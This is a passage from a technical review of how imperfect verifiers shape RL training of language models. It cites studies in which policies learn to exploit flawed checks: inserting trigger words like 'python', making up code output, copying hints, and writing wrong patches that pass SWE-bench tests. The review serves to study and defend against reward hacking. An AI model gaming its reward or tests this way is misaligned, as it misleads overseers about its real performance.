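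Dorner and colleagues (2025) study this trade-off. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) describes their work as an account of how the relationship between accuracy and compute depends on a verifier's ROC curve. Gupta and Joshi also report a theoretical result that the ROC curve near zero false positives caps the accuracy attainable with an imperfect verifier, and that this cap cannot be predicted from measurements made with little compute. The formula suggests that this is because a developer with few samples has to use a lenient threshold, where the curve's shape reveals little about its slope at the strict end.

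The ceiling also matters for training, because some developers build training sets by sampling answers from a model and keeping those the verifier accepts. A new model that fits such a set perfectly reproduces the old model's q on each prompt. Stroebl and colleagues hypothesise that weak models with imperfect verifiers will not produce data good enough to train a competitive reasoning model.

### Two prompts with the same false-positive mass

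The wrong share can rise over a whole set of prompts even if it is constant on each one. Suppose the set has one easy prompt and one hard prompt, and the starting model produces an accepted error on each with probability 0.001. It answers the easy prompt correctly with probability 0.5 and the hard one with probability 0.0001. The wrong share is then 0.001/0.501, or 0.2%, on the easy prompt and 0.001/0.0011, or 91%, on the hard one.

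The pooled wrong share is the average φ over the two prompts divided by the average A. It starts at 0.4% because almost all accepted responses come from the easy prompt. The table shows how the penalised optimum changes as the penalty weakens.

| Penalty β | Acceptance, easy prompt | Acceptance, hard prompt | Average success rate | Pooled wrong share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| starting model | 50.1% | 0.1% | 25.0% | 0.4% |
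| 0.43 | 90.9% | 1.1% | 45.4% | 1.3% |
| 0.14 | 99.9% | 52% | 52.2% | 31% |
| close to 0 | 100% | 100% | 54.4% | 46% |

When every response is accepted, almost half are wrong, although the fraction of accepted responses that are wrong has not changed on either prompt. On the hard prompt, φ has grown from 0.001 to 0.909, a factor of 909, which is the maximum allowed by the ratio bound in the previous section.

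Most of the gain in average success comes early. Between the starting model and β = 0.43, average acceptance rises by 21 points and average success by 20. Between β = 0.43 and full acceptance, they rise by another 54 points and only 9 points respectively. A developer who checked the accepted responses at β = 0.43 would find about one error in 80 and might conclude that it was safe to keep optimising against the verifier.

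The success rate never falls in this example, even on the hard prompt, where it rises from 0.01% to 9%. But training makes the acceptance rate a much worse measure of success. It overstates the average success rate by 0.1 percentage points at the start and by 46 at the end.

When the starting model gives eight responses to the hard prompt, the group contains an accepted one less than 1% of the time. Otherwise the prompt contributes nothing to the GRPO update, so φ can stay low for a long time. But some training methods shift training towards hard prompts as the easy ones run out. Gupta and Joshi mention DAPO, which filters out groups in which every response has the same reward. In the row with β = 0.14, a group of eight from the easy prompt would have mixed verdicts 0.8% of the time, compared with 99% for the hard prompt. Such a filter would therefore leave a training set made almost entirely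 of the hard prompt, where 91% of accepted responses are wrong.

### The answer that starts ahead

The penalised optimum is the policy that training would reach if it could optimise exactly. A policy gradient method instead takes small steps in the direction that raises the acceptance rate fastest, and under the usual parameterisation of the policy, these steps do change q.

Give each response y a number θ(y), its logit, and let its probability be proportional to e^θ(y). This is the softmax policy. The slope of the acceptance rate with respect to one logit is

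∂A/∂θ(y) = π(y) · (V(y) − A)

The factor π(y) arises because changing the logit of a response that the policy rarely produces has little effect on the average reward. Now suppose that a prompt has one correct answer G and one accepted error H, and that training follows the gradient continuously. The logit of G rises at the rate π(G)·(1 − A), and that of H at the rate π(H)·(1 − A). The log of π(H)/π(G) is the difference between the two logits, so it changes at the rate

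(π(H) − π(G)) · (1 − A)

Training increases the ratio of the more likely answer's probability to the less likely answer's. If both logits had risen at the same rate, this ratio would have stayed fixed, as it does under the penalised optimum.

Suppose the correct answer G starts at 20%, the accepted error H at 30% and the only rejected answer at 50%. The sum of the three logits and the difference e^(−θ(G)) − e^(−θ(H)) both stay constant during training. Together they determine the three probabilities for any total probability of acceptance.

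| Acceptance rate | Wrong share q | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (start) | 60% | 20% |
| 85% | 67% | 28% |
| 99% | 83% | 17% |
| 99.9% | 93% | 7% |

The model improves at first because both accepted answers take probability from the rejected one. Once the rejected answer has little probability left, the wrongly accepted answer gains at the expense of the correct one. In the limit, q goes to 100%, but slowly, because the factor 1 − A shrinks as training succeeds. Late in training, the odds of the wrong answer over the correct one grow only with the square root of time.

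If the two starting probabilities are swapped, training favours the correct answer, and q falls from 40% to 7% by the time acceptance reaches 99.9%. The gradient therefore favours whichever accepted answer starts out more probable, whether or not it is correct. In the example with two prompts, if each prompt had one correct answer and one accepted error, training would slowly remove the error from the easy prompt and the correct answer from the hard one.

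Most tasks have many correct answers, however, so correct responses can lose ground to accepted errors even when they start with more total probability. The log of φ/S changes at a rate of 1 − A times the difference between the average probability of an individual accepted error and that of an individual correct response, where the second is subtracted from the first and both averages are weighted by how often the policy produces each response. Suppose a model has 1,000 different ways of solving a problem, each with probability 0.04%, and one wrong stock answer with probability 5%. Correct answers are eight times as common in total, but the stock answer gains on them because it is 125 times as likely as any single solution. An error that the policy can repeat word for word therefore has an advantage over a correct solution that it writes differently each time.

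This calculation gives every response its own logit, which no language model does. A network's parameters affect many responses, so an update that makes one correct solution more likely usually makes similar solutions more likely too. Moya and colleagues present the case of one G and one H as an example and don't claim that every neural policy follows this pattern.

### When responses share parameters

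The general results of Moya and colleagues assume continuous training along the exact gradient. Since S = A·(1 − q), the rate of change of the success rate is

dS/dt = (1 − q) · dA/dt − A · dq/dt

The acceptance rate never falls under this kind of training. Their Proposition 3.1 states that acceptance rises while the success rate falls between some two times if and only if, at some moment, A · dq/dt exceeds (1 − q) · dA/dt. Suppose 80% of responses are accepted (A = 0.8) and 30% of those are wrong (q = 0.3). If acceptance rises by one point, the success rate rises by 0.7 points if q stays fixed, but an increase in q of about 0.9 points cancels the gain. In the table above, the success rate starts to fall at an acceptance rate of about 85%. In the example with two prompts, the overall success rate never falls because each prompt's success rate keeps rising, even though the pooled share of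 accepted responses that are wrong climbs to 46%.

Their Proposition 3.2 gives the condition for q to grow. It uses the score of a group of responses, which is the gradient of the logarithm of the group's total probability. The score has one entry per parameter, giving the relative change in the group's probability for a small change in that parameter. The scores of correct responses, accepted errors and rejected responses are s_G, s_H and s_N. The log of φ/S changes at the rate (s_H − s_G) · g, where g is the gradient of the acceptance rate and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products.

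There are two ways to write g. As the gradient of the total probability of accepted responses, it equals A·[(1 − q)·s_G + q·s_H]. As minus the gradient of the probability of rejection, it equals −(1 − A)·s_N. Adding 1 − A times the first expression to A times the second gives

g = A(1 − A) · [(1 − q)·s_G + q·s_H − s_N]

and putting this into the rate for φ/S gives

A(1 − A) · [ (s_H − s_G)·(s_G − s_N) + q·‖s_H − s_G‖² ]

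The wrong share grows exactly when the bracket is positive. The term with q, which Moya and colleagues call *hack bias* ("hack" is their word for an accepted error), is never negative. It arises because the verifier also rewards accepted errors, so training moves the parameters toward them in proportion to their share.

The other term is *correctness-to-hack leakage*, which depends on whether the changes that make correct responses more likely relative to rejected ones also make accepted errors more likely relative to correct responses. Suppose a single parameter controls how closely a response follows the format that the checker reads, and rejected responses score 0 on this feature, correct ones 1 and accepted errors 2. Learning to follow the format raises the probability of correct responses relative to rejected ones, but it raises the probability of accepted errors even more. Leakage is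 +1, and q grows however small it is at the start. If accepted errors score only 0.5, leakage is −0.5 and hack bias is at most 0.25, so q falls whatever its starting value.

The softmax example with one G, one H and one rejected answer fits the same formula. Its leakage is −1 and its hack bias is 2q, so the bracket is positive when q exceeds one half, meaning H is more likely than G.

This condition applies only at the current policy. Each update changes the scores as well as q, so growth at one moment does not guarantee growth at the next. Still, a larger q increases the hack bias if the scores stay fixed, which creates a feedback loop. Leakage can also stop or reverse this loop, so q alone is not enough to predict the course of training.

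### How accepted errors grew in experiments

Moya and colleagues tested the formula in a bandit small enough to compute every gradient exactly. It has eight prompts, each with 16 correct responses, 16 accepted errors and 16 rejected responses. Four numbers describe each response, and the policy has one weight for each number, shared across all prompts. The first number averages 1 for both correct responses and accepted errors, and 0 for rejected responses. The second averages +1 for accepted errors, −1 for correct responses and −0.5 for rejected ones. The other two are noise.

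At the start of training, leakage is −1 and hack bias is 4q, so the formula predicts the wrong share will grow if it starts above 25%. The experiments used three starting values, each with an acceptance rate of two thirds.

| Starting q | Leakage plus hack bias at the start | Success rate as acceptance rose |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.6 | rose throughout |
| 30% | +0.2 | rose, then fell |
| 50% | +1.0 | fell throughout |

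The reward was the same in all three cases, and only the policy's starting probabilities differed. The terms of Proposition 3.1 also explain why success in the last row did not improve early on. At the start, the rising wrong share lowers success by 0.037 per unit of time, while the rising acceptance rate raises it by only 0.031.

They then kept q at 30% and changed only the rejected responses. When the second number of the rejected responses averaged −1.5, leakage started at +1, and the success rate rose briefly and then fell. When it averaged +0.5, leakage started at −3, and the success rate rose along with acceptance for the whole run. The results differ because training moves the policy away from rejected responses. If the rejected responses and the accepted errors lie on opposite sides of the correct responses, this moves the policy past the correct responses towards the accepted errors.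 A developer who audited only the accepted responses would see no difference between the two cases at the start.

Moya and colleagues found the same three outcomes for the three starting values of q when they replaced the four weights with a small neural network that learns its own features. They also tested the assumption of continuous training for the simpler policy, and discrete steps stayed close to the continuous path, with errors of around 0.01 at the largest step size they tried.

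Their test on a language model is further from the theory. The task is to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits, using a rule table in the prompt. A response is correct if all 12 digits of the final answer are right, but the verifier checks only the last two. Each prompt also contains a hint with the right last pair and a wrong beginning, so copying the hint gives a wrong answer that the verifier accepts. They trained Qwen2-0.5B, a small open model, on examples of correct, hint-copying and rejected responses, then ran GRPO for 20 rounds with 16 responses per round. They did this for two mixtures of examples, with five random seeds for each.

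| Share of rejected examples | | Acceptance rate | Success rate | Wrong share q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | before GRPO | 69.5% | 30.5% | 56.2% |
| 40% | after GRPO | 99.4% | 2.2% | 97.8% |
| 20% | before GRPO | 80.5% | 31.2% | 61.2% |
| 20% | after GRPO | 98.8% | 0.5% | 99.5% |

These results imply that, at least for this model, the wrong share q must have grown within prompts, after only 320 sampled responses. If q had stayed the same on every prompt while acceptance rose to nearly 100%, the success rate would have risen, but it fell. A shift towards hard prompts can't explain the fall either, because it would raise the pooled share without lowering success on any prompt.

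Accepted errors were already in the majority before GRPO in both mixtures, so the experiment doesn't show whether training would have removed them if they had started in the minority, as it did in the bandit with a starting q of 10%. Moya and colleagues point out that changing the examples also changes the scores of the three groups, so comparing the two mixtures doesn't settle this. The experiment is good evidence that GRPO can very quickly amplify an error the model has already learned. It doesn't measure how often a model discovers such an error, because the model had been taught to copy the hint.

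These runs had no KL penalty. With a penalty of weight β, Moya and colleagues prove that in continuous training from the reference model, the divergence is at most the gain in acceptance divided by β, and φ changes by at most the square root of half the divergence. In the first mixture, acceptance could rise by at most 30.5 points, so with β = 1 the bound allows φ to rise by 39 points, from 39% to 78%. With β = 10 it allows only 12 points, but the penalised optimum would then raise acceptance from 69.5% to just 71.6%, which leaves little reason to train. The penalty doesn't depend on which answers are correct, so it penalises changes in either direction to the starting ratio of correct answers to accepted errors. It therefore limits how far φ can move but doesn't guarantee that φ falls or that the success rate rises.

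## Random verifier errors compared with planted triggers

In Moya and colleagues' language-model experiment, GRPO drove the success rate almost to zero because the verifier accepted a copied hint. In some other experiments, models lost almost no performance when researchers flipped a fifth of the verdicts at random. These results can both be true because they involve different kinds of error. Gupta and Joshi observe that a policy can learn to produce or avoid systematic errors, but not random ones.

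### Youden's J

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed how GRPO behaves under random errors. The outcome in their theory depends on Youden's J, a number that statisticians use to rate diagnostic tests:

J = true-positive rate − false-positive rate

The true-positive rate is the fraction of correct responses that the verifier accepts, so J is also 1 minus the sum of the false-negative and false-positive rates. A perfect verifier has J = 1, and a verifier that decides by coin toss has J = 0. J is negative if the verifier accepts a larger fraction of wrong responses than of correct ones.

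Let w be the probability that the policy gives a wrong answer. In a large group, correct responses average J·w above the group's mean reward, and wrong responses average J·(1 − w) below it. GRPO divides these differences by the standard deviation, √(A(1 − A)), so the average advantages of correct and wrong responses differ by J/√(A(1 − A)).

Rad and colleagues sort the possible responses to a prompt into a limited number of approaches, each of them correct or wrong, and give each approach its own logit. For small training steps, and averaging over the luck of sampling, they find that w changes at the rate

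dw/dt = −η · J · w²(1 − w)² · C / √(A(1 − A))

Here η is the learning rate. C lies between 0 and 2 and is larger when the policy concentrates on a few approaches. Every factor other than J is positive, so there are three regimes:

- If J is above zero, w falls towards 0 and the model learns the task.
- If J is zero, w has no systematic tendency to change.
- If J is below zero, w rises towards 1 and the model unlearns whatever it could do.

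As long as J is positive, random errors affect only the speed of learning. Rad and colleagues estimate that training with J = 0.5 takes roughly twice as many steps as with a perfect verifier. The starting model must sometimes answer correctly, because the equation cannot raise a correct approach's probability from zero. A KL penalty changes the endpoint, so w settles between 0 and its value in the reference model.

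In the theory, when J is positive, the most common wrong approaches also shrink fastest, so the remaining wrong answers become more evenly spread. This is the opposite of the softmax example in the previous section, where an accepted error gained on the correct answer because it was common.

### Experiments with random flips

To test the theory, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems and randomly flipped the unit tests' verdicts. They ran GRPO for 1,410 steps with eight responses per prompt and no KL penalty, and repeated each setting five times. The model solved about 12.8% of 594 validation problems before training.

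| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The change of direction at J = 0 agrees with the theory. The experiment was too short to show whether the noisy runs would have caught up with the clean one. The fall at J = −0.1 is surprisingly steep. Rad and colleagues suggest that as the model got worse, more of its responses ran past the length limit and received no reward, which would add false negatives and lower J further.

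False positives do more harm than false negatives at the same J of 0.3. Rad and colleagues' main equation explains this gap better than the late-training rates they connect it with. Under those rates, w shrinks as 1/t² without false negatives and as 1/t with them, so the setting with only false positives should do better, but it did worse. At the starting accuracy, the standard deviation of the verdicts is 0.44 with only false positives and 0.19 with only false negatives, so by the main equation learning should be about 2.3 times as fast with false negatives. This advantage reverses once the model answers more than half of the questions correctly. Random false positives therefore do the most harm on hard tasks, where most responses are wrong.

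In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems with three unit tests each. They scored it on 90 other problems by the share of tests passed, with a small penalty for bad formatting. In their main series, each time a prompt came up, they inverted the test results for its whole group of responses with probability p. The model scored 0.487 before training and 0.890 after training on correct results. Its score stayed within 0.01 of 0.890 for every p they tried up to 20%, but was 0.02 lower at 30% and substantially lower at 40% and above. These differences are uncertain, as the 95% interval at 20% runs from 0.029 below the clean score to 0.018 above it.

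Inverting a whole group reverses every advantage in it. If this happens with probability p, the average advantage is 1 − 2p times the correct one, or 60% of it when p is 20%. This factor equals J when both error rates are p. Errors in individual responses change the order within a group, and they appeared to lower scores more. At p = 10%, the best score was about 0.89 when whole groups were inverted, 0.864 for single responses and 0.854 for single test results, compared with 0.900 for clean training. Most of these comparisons rest on only one or two runs.

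In a small check on multiple-choice science questions, inverting 30% of the groups made no visible difference. The best score was 0.603, compared with 0.600 for clean training and 0.540 for the untrained model. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) reports that Lv and colleagues, in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (2025), argued that training tolerates up to 40% randomly flipped verdicts with little loss. Plesner and colleagues saw a clear drop at that flip rate. J is only 0.2 there, so learning is slow, and the result may depend on how long training lasts. Cai and colleagues reported larger losses from random noise but recovered them by correcting the gradient for known error rates.

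Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with language models that predicted whether each test would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the best score was 0.871. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the score peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652 while the judge's rewards kept rising. Each judge was used in only one run, and the judges differed in both how often they erred and what kinds of errors they made. Still, we would expect the true score to fall while the reward rises if the model had learned to produce errors that the judge accepts.

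### What random flips leave out

Rad and colleagues assume that every wrong answer has the same chance of passing. A policy then gains nothing by repeating a wrong answer that passed, because that answer is no more likely to pass next time than any other wrong answer. When J is positive, every correct answer passes more often than every wrong one, so the policy with the highest acceptance rate is also the most accurate.

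In the earlier example of 1,000 responses, the verifier accepts all 400 correct responses and 30 of the 600 wrong ones, so its false-positive rate is 5% and J is 0.95. Suppose a policy learns to repeat the 30 wrong responses that were accepted. If the verifier's errors are random, it will reject 95% of the repeats. If they are systematic, it will accept every repeat. When the policy produces only those responses, the false-positive rate is then 100% and J is 0, although the verifier has not changed.

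Rad and colleagues allow the error rates to change during training, but this isn't enough to cover systematic errors, because a positive J guarantees progress only if all wrong answers are equally likely to pass. In the softmax example of the previous section, 20% of the model's answers are correct at the start, 30% are wrong but accepted, and 50% are wrong and rejected. J starts at 0.625 and stays positive throughout, since a verifier without false negatives can only reach J = 0 by accepting every wrong answer the model gives. Yet the success rate falls from 28% to 7% late in training.

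Few automatic checks meet this condition exactly, since most are deterministic. Their errors resemble random ones only if the policy cannot find or reproduce what the wrong answers they accept have in common.

### Planted errors in decimal arithmetic

Egashira and colleagues planted systematic errors in a verifier for a task that a program can check perfectly: adding and subtracting three to six decimal numbers, as in 481.869 + 519.413 + 776.7711 − 734.133. They trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. Each of the 500 training steps used 64 new questions with four responses per question. The models started with a success rate of about 20%, and training with accurate verdicts raised it to around 90%.

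The table shows the success rates on 500 new questions, with 16 responses to each. In the tolerance rows, the verifier accepted a wrong answer if it differed from the true one by less than the given fraction. In the keyword rows, it accepted any response that contained the word.

| Error in the verifier | Qwen | OLMo | Course of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6% | 16.2% | |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% | ideal |
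| Random, accepts 20% of wrong answers | 84.0% | 89.7% | delay |
| Random, accepts 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% | delay |
| Random, rejects 20% of correct answers | 85.3% | 89.2% | delay |
| Random, rejects 50% of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% | delay |
| Rejects correct answers with a LaTeX formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% | delay |
| Rejects correct answers without that marker | 85.1% | 84.6% | delay |
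| Tolerance of 10% | 69.2% | 54.3% | plateau |
| Tolerance of 100% | 66.9% | 50.8% | plateau |
| Keyword "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% | plateau |
| Keyword "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% | collapse |

"Delay" means that the success rate lags behind clean training but ends up at a similar level. OLMo had not quite caught up in every such run, and it was still 13.5 points behind when the verifier rejected half of its correct answers. In a plateau, the success rate rises and then levels off too low, while in a collapse it eventually falls.

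Systematic false negatives only delayed training, even when the verifier rejected every answer in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo got past the language detector by inserting repetitive English words. Both models then received rewards for correct answers and improved. A model can avoid these false negatives without getting worse at the task, but avoiding a false positive means giving up a reward.

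The plateau follows from how GRPO and its variants compute advantages. Under the tolerance rule, the false-positive rate rose to nearly 100% by about step 50. Almost every response then passed, so the advantages within a group were zero and the model had nothing more to learn from. When the trigger was "Certainly", the models put the word at the start of a mostly sound solution. When it was "python", they wrote Python-like code that they could not run, then made up its output.

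Once every response contains the keyword, the policy's overall success rate equals the success rate of responses with the keyword, which was still fairly high for "Certainly" and close to zero for "python". The "Certainly" runs also kept much of the ability that clean training produces. With 16 attempts per question, Qwen got at least one correct answer on 90.0% of questions, compared with 91.0% after clean training. For "python" the figure was 4.0%, down from 86.2% before training.

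The pattern was similar in three repeated runs, with two other training algorithms and with a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model, was a partial exception. It never wrote "python", so that trigger did no harm. But it reached a lower plateau with "Certainly", and tolerance made it collapse unless the margin was as small as 0.01%.

### Conditional advantage and starting frequency

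To explain why one keyword did so much more damage, Egashira and colleagues define the conditional advantage of a trigger t:

C(t) = average of A*(y) over the responses y that contain t

A* is the advantage a response would receive from a perfect verifier. Suppose one response in a group of four is correct. Its advantage is +1.73, and the other three have −0.58 each. The trigger's conditional advantage is the mean A* of the responses that contain it. If the trigger appears in the correct response and one wrong response, this mean is +0.58. If it appears only in wrong responses, the mean is −0.58. A positive value means responses with the trigger tend to be better than average.

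They then tested whether this number predicts the outcome. From 10,240 responses by the untrained OLMo model, they picked three-word phrases that appeared in 5% to 15% of responses. They trained a separate model for each of the 30 phrases with a positive conditional advantage and for a quarter of the 119 phrases with a negative one. In each run, the verifier accepted any response containing the phrase. Four of the runs show the pattern.

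| Phrase | Frequency before training | Conditional advantage | Success rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

Phrases with a positive conditional advantage led to a plateau whether they were common or rare, because the model learned them along with correct solutions. For phrases with a negative conditional advantage, the outcome depended heavily on how common the phrase was at the start. When the phrase was "reason step by", the model repeated the instructions in the prompt and never gave an answer. "Let me verify" had almost the same conditional advantage but was half as common, and the model learned to solve the problems without it.

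The softmax gradient from the previous section suggests a reason. Training raises the logit of an accepted response in proportion to its current probability, so the model learns a rare trigger slowly at first, and its correct solutions have time to improve. Once its solutions pass most of the time, using the trigger adds little reward.

These runs also show how little J reveals in advance. Since "reason step by" appeared in 12.8% of responses and about 84% of responses were wrong, the verifier accepted at most about 15% of wrong answers at the start. J was therefore at least 0.85. With random false positives at a rate of 20%, J was only 0.8, and the same model reached 89.7% instead of 2%. (The phrase experiments lasted at most 300 steps rather than 500, which cannot account for such a gap.)

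The trigger does less damage when it is unreliable. When a response with "python" passed only 80% of the time, training was much slower but did not fully collapse, and Qwen's success rate began to recover after about 100 steps. At 50%, the models did not exploit the trigger at all. This resembles the two-armed bandit, in which the false arm wins only if it is accepted more often than an honest attempt. Honest attempts improve during training and eventually pass about 90% of the time, which is more often than a trigger that works 80% of the time but less often than one that always works.

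Some systematic errors are also hard to exploit. When the verifier accepted any response within a certain length range, the false-positive rate mostly stayed below 30% and training was only delayed. Wider ranges, and ranges near the models' usual length of about 300, were easier to hit and led to something closer to a plateau.

Errors can also interact. In one experiment, the verifier rejected every English response and accepted every non-English response that contained "Certainly". Qwen switched to Chinese, stopped using the word and was only delayed. OLMo collapsed completely under the same rules.

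### A narrower tolerance that did more harm

A verifier that accepts approximate answers normally allows errors in both directions. Egashira and colleagues kept only the half of the accepted range above the true answer or only the half below it. The verifier then accepted fewer wrong answers from the starting model, but the trained models did worse than those trained with the full range, especially OLMo.

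A verifier that accepts only answers on one side of the truth may push the model to overestimate or underestimate. Suppose the true answer is 100 and the model's errors are spread evenly up to 5 units either side of its target. If the verifier accepts anything from 90 to 110, a model that aims at 100 always passes, so it has no reason to aim elsewhere. If the verifier accepts only 100 to 110, aiming at 100 passes about half the time and aiming at 105 always passes, so the stricter verifier rewards the model for aiming too high.

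### Training partly on a true checker

Egashira and colleagues also tried replacing the faulty verifier with a perfect one at regular intervals. For triggers that caused a plateau, using the perfect verifier in one step out of 10 (50 of the 500 steps, or 12,800 checked responses) was enough to turn most of the damage into a delay. For a trigger that caused a collapse, using it in one step out of 10 only slowed the collapse, and preventing the collapse required the perfect verifier in one step out of two.

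In most cases this did not remove the trigger. The false-positive rate still rose to 100% on the steps with the faulty verifier, but the models learned to combine the trigger with correct reasoning. Because the faulty verifier then accepted everything, its steps produced zero advantage and the models learned only from the perfect verifier's steps, which is why training was slow but still worked. The faulty verifier's acceptance rate was therefore useless as a measure of progress, even in the runs that succeeded because of the perfect verifier.

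### Wrong reference answers from the model's own mistakes

If a question's reference answer is wrong, a grader that compares responses with it rejects correct responses and accepts the same wrong answer every time. These errors are systematic, but they don't give the model a single keyword it can learn and use on every question. The model can exploit such an error more easily if it is already likely to give the accepted wrong answer.

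In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on an unfavourable case: maths problems whose reference answers were the same model's mistakes. The data came from an earlier paper, *Spurious Rewards* (2025), which reported that training on entirely wrong answers came within 5% of clean training on MATH-500, a standard set of maths problems. Zhu and Kang checked 20 of the supposedly wrong answers and found that eight were correct. After a fuller check with language models and manual inspection, they removed 16.4% of the data, which left 12,769 problems.

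After training on the cleaned set of wrong answers, the model scored 9.0% lower on MATH-500 than after training on correct ones, and 10.0% and 8.5% lower on two sets of competition problems. Its average reward during training was about 2.5 times as high as with correct answers, because it could earn rewards for answers it already tended to give. Its responses were also less varied, with entropy 9% lower on average. Zhu and Kang call this a confirmation bias loop.

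J does not predict this outcome well either. If every reference is wrong, the true-positive rate is zero and J cannot be positive, so the theory of Rad and colleagues gives no reason to expect an improvement and predicts a decline if any wrong answers pass. Yet the model's single-attempt accuracy on the benchmarks ended slightly higher than before training. This is probably because the model learned to format its answers correctly, since rewarding only correct formatting led to accuracy at least as high. When the model had several attempts, it solved fewer problems than before training.

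The damage grew with the share of wrong references, from 1.5% when a tenth were wrong to 9.8% when all were. With half of them wrong, Zhu and Kang tried five modified training algorithms, including one by Cai and colleagues that received the true error rates. All five remained 3.1% to 7.3% behind GRPO on clean data. Zhu and Kang therefore object to experiments with random flips, such as those of Lv and colleagues. They argue that practical verifiers are usually deterministic and that their errors depend on the question. Their own experiment cannot separate the effects of false positives and false negatives, because each wrong reference causes both.

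Zhu and Kang found a similar loss with human errors. They found mistakes in 372 of 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries. Across five models with 32 billion to 685 billion parameters, training on the original examples gave 5.7% to 12.1% lower accuracy than training on the corrected ones.

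## Incomplete tests as the reward for code and logic tasks

Any finite set of tests leaves most inputs unchecked, so a test suite can accept incorrect programs even if nobody has planted errors in it. The following program should return the largest number in a list.

```
def largest(numbers):
    best = 0
    for n in numbers:
        if n > best:
            best = n
    return best
```

Suppose a program is meant to return the largest number in a list. It passes three reasonable tests, returning 3 for [3, 1, 2], 7 for [7] and 9 for [4, 9, 9], but for [−5, −2] it returns 0, which isn't in the list. A correct program passes every valid test, so failing one proves that a program is wrong. Passing a set of tests only shows that the program is right on those inputs, which isn't sufficient to prove it correct.

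Adding tests helps, but catching a rare mistake takes many of them. If a program is wrong on 1% of inputs and the tests use random inputs, it passes three tests 97% of the time, 100 tests 37% and 300 tests 5%. Once a developer has chosen the tests, the verifier's errors are systematic rather than random.

Liu, Xia and colleagues measured the effect in 2023 with EvalPlus, which produced the larger test suites HumanEval+ and MBPP+. According to Gupta and Joshi, giving HumanEval about 80 times as many tests lowered measured pass rates by up to 28.9%. The extended tests also had an unreliable basis, since 11% of HumanEval's own reference solutions had mistakes.

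### Wrong patches that pass a project's own tests

Coding agents now also train on larger tasks that require repairing a real software project. In SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of this kind, each task is an issue (a bug report or feature request) from an open-source project, and the project's tests check the agent's patch. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, measured how many of these tasks have tests that accept a wrong patch.

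For each of 49 tasks, a language model received the issue, the tests and the first 30 lines of the official fix, and proposed up to three patches meant to pass the tests without solving the issue. Another model then wrote a short program that ran each passing patch and the official fix on 6 to 12 inputs. A patch counted as an exploit only if it behaved differently from the official fix on at least one input.

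| Attacker | Tasks that accept a patch with different behaviour | Tasks where it differs on an input the issue describes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, without the official fix | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The right-hand column is safer to rely on, because a patch can differ from the official fix on some unrelated input and still be a valid solution. The rates also depend heavily on the attacker. A policy in training doesn't have access to the official fix, so the last row is the closest to its situation.

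Comparing patches with the official fix was essential, because when the attacker hadn't seen the fix, 31% of its passing "exploits" were the fix itself. The first version of Rajan's audit lacked this check and reported a rate of 28.6%, but for three of the 14 tasks it flagged, only the correct solution had passed. On R2E-Gym, a collection of training tasks, Rajan found that between 2 and 4 of 16 usable tasks accept a wrong patch.

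All these figures count tasks for which some wrong patch passes. They don't give the false-positive mass φ or the wrong share q, which depend on how often a policy writes such a patch. To estimate q, Rajan used the training data of SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open coding agent fine-tuned on 5,016 recorded attempts that had all passed the tests. Rajan ran 873 of the submitted patches alongside the reference fix, leaving out those with identical text. On a case described in the issue, 19.4% gave a different result from the reference. A language model judged most of these differences harmless (a different ordering, for instance) but called 6.9% of the 873 patches wrong fixes. With a second model as reviewer, the figure was 6.4% if both had to call a patch wrong and 10.5% if either was enough. The same procedure gave 5.4% for R2E-Gym's training data and 2.3% for a sample of NVIDIA's Open-SWE-Traces.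 No person labelled any of these cases.

Estimates of q depend heavily on the standard of proof. On another benchmark, DeepSWE 1.1, Rajan's attacker got a wrong patch past the tests on 9 of 112 tasks, but only 12 of 1,344 passing patches from five leading models (0.9%) met Rajan's criteria for a wrong fix. Rajan notes that TestJack, a different audit with its own models and rules, rejects 43.5% of passing attempts on DeepSWE. These estimates are too far apart to establish q for current coding agents.

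### Training on three tests or a hundred

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) measures what happens to a model trained on incomplete tests, which an audit of the tests can't show. The tasks came from MBPP, which has about three tests per problem. MBPP+ adds about 105 more. Zhang trained one copy of a model with the original tests as the reward and another with only the added tests. Both used GRPO without a KL penalty on the same 250 problems for 400 steps. Zhang repeated this with five random seeds for each of three small models, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, deepseek-coder-1.3b and Llama-3.2-1B. An accepted error here is a program that passes the original tests but fails the added ones.

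In the Qwen runs, the original tests gave 8.37 percentage points more reward than the added tests. But when Zhang used the added tests to score both copies of the model on 292 problems outside the training set, the copy trained on the added tests scored only 0.20 points higher than the copy trained on the original tests. The one-sided 95% upper bound on this gap was 0.75 points, half the 1.5-point margin Zhang had set in advance.

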